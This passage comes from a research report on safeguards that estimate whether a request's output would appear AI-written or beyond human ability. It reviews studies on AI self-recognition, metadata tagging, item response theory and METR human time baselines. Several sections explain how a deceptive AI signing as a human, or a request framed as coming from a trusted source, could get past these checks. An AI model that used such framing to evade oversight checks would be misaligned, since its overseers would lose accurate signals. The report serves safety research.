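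An experiment on ability would have to keep the style fixed. For example, a user could compare the model's credence after "The team proved the theorem in ten years" and "The team proved the theorem in one night". If the credence is higher after the second sentence, the prose cannot be the cause, though the model might still be expecting fiction about AI. The proposed nanotechnology test has the same advantage, because it states an achievement without supplying AI-written text.

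### Whether models recognise their own text

Self-recognition matters because a predictor that recognises its own output may continue it the way a similar model would. The usual test resembles the one in *AwarenessBench* (2026), where a model continues a 128-character passage and later has to tell its continuation from the human original. The model doesn't remember writing the continuation, so it can only use regularities in the text.

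Results have been mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models rarely claimed a text as their own, and that when asked which of ten models had written a text, they did about as well as chance. Similarly, in Laubrock's pilot work, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own chat messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier research in which the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own writing across several tasks, while its base model did poorly. Another study, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it.

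A model's predictions can differ after it reads its own text, even if it doesn't identify the text as its own when asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of models' predictions. In post-trained models, entropy was lower after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both models were playing a pirate or a scientist. In Llama 3.1 70B, entropy was lowest when the model had both written and read the text as its default assistant. Only asking a model whether it wrote a text could therefore miss a difference in its predictions.

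The newest models are better at identifying an AI's family than the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for nearly all texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but Desai and colleagues report that it identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. One likely reason for these errors is that a model's training data contains little or no writing by the newest models, including itself. This limits how much more precise the check can become by asking which AI wrote a text. Users would like to separate harmless chatbots from a hostile AI, but a predictor has no samples from a hostile superintelligence and may attribute its text to a familiar AI.

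### The growing share of AI text

The probability that an AI is the author also depends on how common AI writing is. Visokay and colleagues estimated this from more than five million web pages, using two detectors and correcting for their errors. By August 2026, about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text, up from almost none before 2022. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Not all of these pages end up in training data, but filtering them for quality may not remove the AI text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AIs produced 31% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026.

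Suppose AIs are three times as likely as people to produce a particular text. If 1% of similar texts come from AIs, the predictor's credence that an AI wrote this one should be about 3%. If 25% do, it should be 50%, even though the text and the difficulty of the task are the same. A threshold that worked for a model trained on older data would therefore stop many more harmless requests in a newer model. Most of the additional AI text is presumably advertising, news and other routine writing, so the credence in AI authorship rises more than the chance that the author is hostile.

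The prior probability of AI authorship also depends on where the text seems to come from. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites contain AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. Presenting a request as a page from a well-known institution should therefore lower the predictor's credence that an AI wrote it, if the predictor treats the source as real.

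An early date can have a similar effect. In about a tenth of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the text predated language models. When it used this argument on texts in which an AI had written up human ideas, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35%. But dates rarely decided the verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the leading models changed at most four of their verdicts on prose or on ideas.

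### Metadata tags

Training the model on labeled data could make its answer depend less on how the question is worded. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scheme in which developers insert each document's web address and date between special markers at random points in the text. A user can then add the opening marker anywhere and read the address and date that the model predicts. If developers also label the AI outputs they find in the training data, the same method can show when the model is predicting another AI. Because developers supply the labels, the method does not rely on authors being honest about who they are.

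Developers have other reasons to keep such labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of training documents and found that users could then steer the model by adding an address to the prompt. A similar experiment in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reached the usual performance with 60 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference.

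However, putting an address at the start of a document teaches the model to use a label rather than infer one from the text. This placement may even make inference harder. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring hidden properties from short prompts, but did about as well on longer ones. That would be a drawback for checking short requests. Placing the label at a random point in the document might avoid this problem, because the model would often have to predict the label after reading part of the text.

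The labels also have to be accurate. Developers can't ask the author of every web page, so they would probably use a detector to decide which pages came from an AI. The model would then learn to predict the detector's labels, and would rely on style as the detector does.

### An AI that signs as a human

A byline is part of the text, so a predictor that imitates a deceptive author also imitates the author's signature. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to a deceptive AI having written a text and 40% to a person. If the AI would sign with a human name 99% of the time, the probability of a human byline is

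0.40 + 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.994.

The check then gives a 0.6% chance of an AI author when the predictor's actual credence is 60%. The prediction is still correct, because a human name is the most likely continuation.

Asking "Was this written by a human or an AI?" does not fully solve this problem, because a pure predictor continues with the answer it expects to find there, which may be that of an ordinary reader whom the AI has fooled. A metadata tag is more useful, but only to the extent that the people or programs adding the tags would have recognized AI authors posing as humans. In the example above, the probability of an AI tag is 30% if they would have caught half of such authors and zero if they would have caught none.

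An experiment by Desai and colleagues shows that a model can mistake its own imitation of a person for that person's writing. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each. They then asked the same model which person had written them. The model was very familiar with 166 of the users and had recognised their real comments. For 74 of these users, it attributed at least one imitation to the person it had imitated. The question assumed a human author, so the experiment did not test whether Opus 5.5 would have attributed the comments to an AI.

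## Estimating how hard a task is for people before it is run

An AI that signs its work as a human can defeat a check on who the author is. A difficulty estimator doesn't depend on authorship, because it predicts how hard people would find the task. Exam boards have long needed to know how hard a new question is before they use it in a real exam. They usually find out by trying it on students, which can take months, so researchers have looked for quicker estimates based on the text of a task, how AI models perform on it, or the internal states of a model that has read it.

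### Item response theory

If 80% of a class answers a question correctly, the question may be easy or the class may be strong. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, separates the two by estimating an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty *b* for each question on one shared scale. Its two-parameter version also gives each question a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The probability of a correct answer is

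P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a question has difficulty *b* = 1 and discrimination *a* = 2, a test-taker with ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time and one with ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time. If *a* is only 0.5, the rates are 62% and 38%, so a single answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

The test-takers can also be AI models. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit a table of their successes and failures. Not every model has to try every task, because models that tried several tasks link those tasks on a common scale. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. A difficulty of 3 therefore means only that the task is harder for these models than one rated 2. Learning anything about people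 from the scale requires comparing it with human results.

### From model results to human time

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) made that comparison using the time people need to complete a task. They combined the results of many AI models on five collections of tasks. One collection, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains 170 tasks in software and AI research. METR had recorded how long each takes a person who knows the field but not the specific task. The other four cover repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench), work from 44 occupations (GDPval) and computer security contests (Cybench).

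The combined table had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task, but this was enough to estimate the difficulty of the tasks. When the researchers deleted half of the results at random, the difficulties estimated from the remaining half had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original estimates. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

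On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose in a nearly straight line with difficulty:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept.

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. A task three units harder than another should therefore take people about 11.5 times as long.

Liu and colleagues had a reason to expect a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. If AI capability grows exponentially, ability on this scale rises at a steady rate over the years. METR had found that the length of the tasks the best models can complete, measured in human time, also grows exponentially. Ability should therefore rise linearly with the logarithm of human time, and so should difficulty, because it is on the same scale. This argument concerns the best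 models over several years, so it does not guarantee that any particular task lies close to the line.

The researchers then tested the line on two collections whose human times they had not used to fit it. In SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the repairs into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The BRIDGE estimates rose from band to band and matched the bands better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 from the task descriptions. The two models' guesses clustered together and differed little between the longer bands. A simpler method, based on the share of models that solved each task, underestimated the times.

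Cybench records how long people took to reach the first solution to each task. The BRIDGE estimates were within a factor of two of this time for 92.3% of the tasks, with an R² of 0.45. Both figures can be true if most of the tasks took similar amounts of time, because estimates can then easily be within a factor of two without explaining much of the variation. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

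The Cybench test is more convincing than the SWE-bench one because it uses recorded times. The SWE-bench bands are annotators' judgments, which can be wrong. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional estimated that a set of financial modelling tasks would take an average of 12.5 hours each. Analysts took more than 18 hours on average, with individual tasks ranging from 6.5 to 35 hours.

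The method's drawback as a safeguard is that models have to attempt the task first. If the predictor makes the attempt, it may already imitate a hostile author. Weaker models could make the attempts instead, and a program could mark their work so that nobody has to read it. That is practical for code with tests, but not for an essay or a research plan. For GDPval, Liu and colleagues had to use a language model as the judge.

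### Estimates from the request alone

Besides ranking tasks by entropy alone, Krsteski and Meyer built a fuller estimator that also works without attempts at the task. It combines entropy from five models, the disagreement between those models, facts about the benchmark, the structure of the task description and a numerical summary of the description's meaning. They trained it to predict task difficulties, which they had computed from the results of 497 AI agents with a one-parameter item response theory model that treats all tasks as equally discriminating.

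The fuller estimator reached a rank correlation of 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on new ones. In a variant of this test, it picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark about 68% of the time when the benchmark was familiar and 60% when it was new, compared with 50% for guessing.

Krsteski and Meyer also show that a common measure, AUC, can make such weak results look good. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. An estimator that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty scored 0.806, even though this cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

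All of these figures concern difficulty for AI agents. Krsteski and Meyer separately compared their estimates with human times for 1,676 tasks, and found rank correlations of 0.42 on familiar benchmarks and 0.46 on new ones. This comparison started from difficulties fitted to agents' results, so it tests the same idea as BRIDGE, not the estimator that reads only the request. The average error was about 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, but they do not state the base, so this cannot be converted into a factor.

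These correlations are much weaker than the correlation of 0.9 on METR's tasks (R² = 0.81). METR's tasks range from single steps on a computer to AI research projects, and a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. Estimating human time from the request alone would require predicting difficulty for agents from the text, then using that to predict difficulty for people. If the errors in the two steps are unrelated, the correlations roughly multiply, leaving only about 0.1 for a new kind of task, which is too weak to support a decision about a single request.

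### Asking models what people find hard

A user could also ask a language model how hard people would find the task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models this way in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using four sets of exam questions for which they had real students' results. One set contained 667 medical licensing questions, each answered by more than 300 medical students. The models saw the correct answers, but their ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. The average was 0.41 for the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, and 0.13 for the medical questions.

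More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. Advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. The models' ratings also agreed with one another more than with the students, so a second model's rating is less independent than it seems.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found the same tendency in newer models. They asked models to sort 1,443 reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best language model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.578. ConvBERT, a small model they trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, reached 0.625. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, and all the language models struggled to recognise the hard questions. For a safeguard, underestimating difficulty is worse than overestimating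 it, because it lets difficult requests through.

Difficulty may be hard to estimate partly because a question's text contains too little information about it. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that earlier studies recovered only limited information about difficulty from the text of medical questions. The paper instead gives a language model the questions together with their measured difficulty, so that the model can derive a scoring guide.

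Models estimate the difficulty of school mathematics questions better by answering as students than by rating the questions. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used open models to simulate classes of students at four skill levels. The simulated classes' success rates on 631 multiple-choice questions from a national US assessment correlated with those of real students at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

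Google's Gemma models, which were relatively weak at mathematics, gave the best predictions, perhaps because they made more realistic mistakes. But weaker models did not always predict better. Qwen3-4B predicted the students' results better than Llama 3.1 8B in all three grades, although it answered 93% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 81%.

Strong models are poor at answering like weak students. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a weak student, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Models can also confuse their own speed with a person's. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o greatly overestimated how long they would take, often giving times more typical of people.

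### Reading difficulty from internal states

A model's internal states contain more information about human difficulty than its answers do, much as Laubrock found for authorship. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models. Each probe estimated a problem's difficulty from a weighted sum of the model's activations after the model had read the problem but before it wrote anything. The best rank correlations with human difficulty were 0.88 for US mathematics competition problems and 0.81 for programming contests. The best correlation was only 0.58 for school arithmetic problems, whose difficulty labels were based on how often AI models solved them.

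The arithmetic problems also differed from the others in content, so this comparison could not show whether difficulty for people is easier to read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same competition problems to test probes for both human difficulty and the model's own success rate. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was allowed to reason for longer, the figure for its success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the figure for human difficulty stayed at about 0.83. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

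This is promising for a difficulty check, because a very capable predictor might still contain information about whether people would find a task hard. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove this information. When Lugoloobi and Russell followed one small model through such training, the probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those based on AI results became up to 50% less accurate.

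But the probes may rely heavily on vocabulary, since a simple method based only on which words a problem contained reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues also did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on olympiad problems correctly rated school arithmetic as easier. This is encouraging, but a safeguard needs to generalise in the opposite direction, from problems people have solved to problems they cannot solve, and the training labels contain no examples of the latter.

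### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose a user wants a program that merges two customer databases and has set a limit of eight hours' work by a skilled programmer. Before asking the predictor, the user gives the task to three weaker models with known abilities of 2, 3 and 4, and a program tests their code. They succeed in 12%, 50% and 88% of attempts, which fits a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 2. If the fitted line gives 15 minutes for a task of difficulty 0, the estimated human time is

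15 × 2.26³ ≈ 173 minutes,

or just under three hours.

The user also has to allow for error. If the true time is within a factor of two of the estimate, as it was for 92.3% of the Cybench tasks, it lies between 1.4 and 5.8 hours. That whole range is below eight hours, so the request passes. With a factor of four, the range is 0.7 to 11.5 hours, which extends past eight, so the user should split the task further. The weaker correlations that Krsteski and Meyer found suggest that a factor of two is too narrow for kinds of work that nobody has timed.

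Allowing for tasks to take twice as long as estimated, a request passes the eight-hour limit check if its estimate is four hours or less. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, about 4% of tasks take more than twice as long as estimated, so about 4% of requests estimated at exactly four hours would exceed the limit. Allowing for a factor of four would catch most of these but would also stop every request estimated at more than two hours, many of which people could finish in an afternoon. An occasional ten-hour task does little harm, because it is still far below the human ceiling.

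### Whether tasks that are hard for models are hard for people

Using model results in this way assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people. Li and colleagues tested this by computing difficulty from the answers of 21 models and comparing it with difficulty for students.

| Exam | Rank correlation between difficulty for models and for students | Share of the students' hardest third that over 90% of models solved | Share of the students' easiest third that most models failed |
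|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The orderings agree only weakly, and on the medical exam they hardly agree. Models are trained on far more medical text than any student reads, so questions that test rare knowledge are easy for them. The link was much stronger on METR's tasks, perhaps because these are mostly practical work, where every additional step gives both people and models another chance to fail. Liu and colleagues say their method would need extending to cover tasks that depend mainly on knowledge.

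The method misses tasks that are hard for people but easy for models, and the formula makes this worse for capable models. If a model succeeds at a task at least half the time, the task's fitted difficulty should not exceed the model's ability, so the estimated human time should not exceed the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Liu and colleagues put this length at about two hours for the best models of late 2025.

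Suppose it is two days for a newer model. The estimator will then assign two days or less to any problem that the model usually solves, however long people have worked on it. If Claude could settle the invariant subspace problem in most attempts, the estimator would assign that problem two days or less, despite decades of unsuccessful human effort.

A leaked solution can have a similar effect. Krsteski and Meyer describe a software repair task that an OpenAI audit cited as an example of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen it in training. Agents solved it 72% of the time, and it was easier for them than the estimator had predicted from its description.

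Tasks that are easy for people but hard for models cause false alarms. They are very rare in the exams, where at most 1.3% of the easiest questions were answered incorrectly by most models, but exams contain only a narrow range of tasks. A clear example from outside the exams is Yudkowsky's web page of products followed by their prime factors, which is easy to write but hard to predict.

Models can also fail because a task is faulty. In another example from Krsteski and Meyer, the estimator predicted average difficulty for a software repair, but the description lacked necessary information and agents succeeded only 9% of the time. The OpenAI audit found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 frequently failed tasks from the same benchmark. When every available model fails, the request may therefore need rewriting.

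### Beyond the longest timed task

The estimates are least reliable for the tasks that are most important for a check to stop. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because they could not estimate its difficulty reliably. Suppose the strongest available model has an ability of 4 and attempts a task with a discrimination of 2. It has a 98% chance of failing if the task's difficulty is 6 and a chance of over 99.99% if it is 10, so a failure barely helps distinguish the two difficulties. Yet the fitted line gives 26 times as much human time for a difficulty of 10 as for 6.

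Tasks that every model solves are also uninformative. In the medical exam, about three-quarters of the questions were solved by more than 90% of the models. An estimator needs models with abilities close to the difficulty of the task, so developers would have to keep older models available for easier tasks. For the hardest requests, the only model close enough may be the predictor itself, and the check is supposed to prevent running it on those requests.

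Even if the difficulty is known, converting it into human time requires extending the line far beyond the data. Suppose the longest timed task took 24 hours. Five years of full-time work by one person is about 10,000 hours, which is 7.4 units further along the line. A task estimated at five years would take about two if each of those units multiplied the time by 2 instead of 2.26, and more than ten if each multiplied it by 2.5. Both calculations assume that the line stays straight, which nobody can check without timing people on projects that last for years. Times for individuals also do not show how long a group would take.

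Human time is undefined for a task that nobody can do, such as factoring RSA-2048, but the formula still produces an estimate. With the line from the database example, a difficulty of 20 corresponds to about 345 years of continuous work. One cannot tell from that estimate whether a hundred people could finish in a few years or no group ever could.

The share of people who succeed within a fixed time is a better measure for such tasks, because it is zero when nobody can do them. A user could require that at least half of skilled programmers succeed within eight hours. Estimating that share requires records of the people who failed or gave up as well as the times of those who finished.

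## Measuring what people can do

Measuring what share of people can do a task requires asking people to try it and recording every attempt. The other checks on difficulty depend on such trials. BRIDGE could convert model results into human time only because METR had already timed people, and probes for human difficulty are trained on the results of people who took an exam or entered a contest.

### How METR timed people

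*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR collected human times for 170 tasks. The easiest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the tasks that take less than a minute, using a web app that timed them more precisely. In total, they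 all made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

Each task's rating is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. METR preferred the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicts models' results better. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human times. The machine learning research tasks are all rated at eight hours, because people had that long to get the best score they could.

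On tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out of the ratings. Kwa and colleagues explain that many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. The pay also encouraged people to guess, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter. Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in the ratings of the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. This can seriously mislead a difficulty check. If ten programmers try a task, four finish in about three hours and six are still stuck after eight, METR's method rates the task at three hours. That rating is well within an eight-hour limit, but only 40% of the programmers met the limit.

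### What a 50% time horizon means

METR uses the human times to measure models. It fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

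A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

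Humans have completed each of METR's original tasks at least once, so none is beyond human ability. But an agent can still exceed human level by working faster, for example by producing a year's worth of research overnight.

When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the contractors, they got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They think the pay scheme made this figure too low. The result still shows how much a human baseline can depend on what people are paid for persisting.

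### Whose time the ratings measure

Kwa and colleagues compared the contractors, who were new to each task, with maintainers of one of METR's code repositories, using real problems from that repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Whether a fast solution is surprising therefore depends on who the text presents as its author.

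Ratings for short tasks also include time that has little to do with difficulty. Recordings of 50 attempts show that on many 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain a result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A straight line like the one in BRIDGE may therefore be least reliable in that range.

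Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using unrealistic tasks and a very small, biased sample of its researchers' peers. The bias towards highly trained people would be a serious flaw in an estimate of what a median human can do. It matters less for an estimate of the human ceiling, which concerns the most capable groups, but the small sample is a problem for both estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these weaknesses change the results. An error in human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had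 attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look easier than they are for a typical professional.

Random errors in the ratings probably create a bias in the other direction, inflating the 50% horizons of the most capable models (METR, March 2026). One correction method lowers these horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. A check needs the human times themselves, and for those an error of about a factor of two is more realistic than one of a few per cent.

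### When models outgrew the tasks

A horizon can be estimated precisely only if the model fails some of the tasks. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that few were still beyond the latest models. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

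Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR could measure well. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. On May 8, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions cheaper options, such as calibrating AI judges to estimate how long tasks take. The commenter expects many new measures would not be in human hours. METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

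METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

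METR's human completion times are as accurate as they were before the tasks became too easy for models. A task that took programmers eight hours in 2024 is still a good example of an eight-hour task for people without AI. A check with a limit of one working day can therefore still use these times, but they provide little basis for a limit of several weeks.

### Sustained work by a group

Public competitions offer one way to study longer projects. In July 2026, METR used a competition to illustrate a new measure, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

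METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

Nobody had recorded the hours they worked, so METR estimated them. Two prolific contributors reported spending an average of about 24 hours on each of six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. Its estimates for those six totaled about 37% less than the contributors reported, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the model estimated about 7.

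METR concluded that people had spent about 1,650 hours, and that each recent 1% improvement took around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Early improvements cost about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly adapting known techniques. The total leaves out much of the background work; one contributor reported spending about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement costs people $2,500, Claude Opus 4.8 has an expenditure horizon of $3,300. At $1,000 per 1%, the horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

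For a difficulty check, the history of the records is more useful than the horizons. After the 19th record, contributors reduced training time by 57%, but no single contribution accounted for more than 8%. A request for one new change that saves 30% would therefore be unusual. But 1,650 hours is less than one person's full-time working year. Ten people working for five years would put in about 100,000 hours, or sixty times as many, and it is unclear whether each improvement would keep taking the same number of hours.

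### Experts and skill tiers

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how one trial can yield several human baselines. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025, Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts to a competition at MIT. Eight teams had 4.5 hours to work on 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI.

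The average team solved 19% of the problems, and all the teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, between the two human scores. The combined score favors people because it gives them eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. The team average, however, understates what people can do, since no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Adjusting for the mix of difficulty in the full FrontierMath set raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%, but Epoch AI was not sure the adjustment was sound.

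Between them, the teams solved eight of the 23 problems. The other 15 are clearly within human ability too, because mathematicians wrote them and worked out the answers. Epoch AI had to remove one problem because its author was taking part. The teams may have lacked the right specialist or enough time.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, tried to place models and nine tiers of people, from the average human to a committee of domain experts, on a common scale. A single scale was insufficient because most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The analysis therefore uses item response theory with four abilities instead of one.

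The best models ranked above every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but still below the experts in abstract puzzles. In long practical tasks, they had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist by late summer 2026. These differences are another reason to set a separate limit for each kind of work.

Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so these placements depend partly on assumptions, for example that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. A committee's exam score is also weak evidence of what the committee could achieve in five years, so the committee tier may not be close to the human ceiling.

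### What failed attempts show

Suppose five people try a task and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁵. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

At the 95% level, the result is therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 45%. Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate that still fits |
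|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At $50 an hour, 299 attempts of eight hours each would cost about $120,000 for one task. The calculation also assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people the user has in mind. If one professional in a thousand could do the task easily and the rest could not do it at all, five chosen at random would all fail 99.5% of the time.

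One success proves that people can do the task, but if only one of five people tested succeeds, the true success rate could still be as low as about 1%. Whether a low rate makes the output improbable depends on how the text presents it. Suppose one contestant in 200 can solve a problem, and the prior odds of a manipulative AI are 1 in 10,000. A request that presents the solution as an ordinary contestant's then carries a risk of about 2%. If such contests nearly always have at least one solver, presenting the solution as the best entry reduces the risk to about 0.01%.

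The human ceiling cannot be measured directly, because it is the best result that any group could achieve. Trials can show that a task is safely below the ceiling, but they can hardly ever show that it is above, because another group might have succeeded where one failed. A single trial with ten people working for five years would cost $5 million at METR's minimum rate. Five would cost $25 million, and even if all five failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. The five groups also could not all include the same best people.

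### How AI help spoils new baselines

If participants secretly use AI, a task looks easier for people than it is, and the check will pass requests it should stop. METR reviewed its recordings and excluded attempts that used disallowed AI tools. But people had access to AI tools in its eight-hour research tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised participants' scores.

Records of ordinary work are harder to keep free of AI contributions. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some authors may also use AI without saying so. An AI had produced at least one of the NanoGPT speedrun records before METR's agents started work.

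Even when a trial bans AI, participants still know what AI has already discovered, such as Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. Their results therefore don't measure what people could have done without AI, though they suit a request that describes an author in 2027, who would also know about the counterexample.

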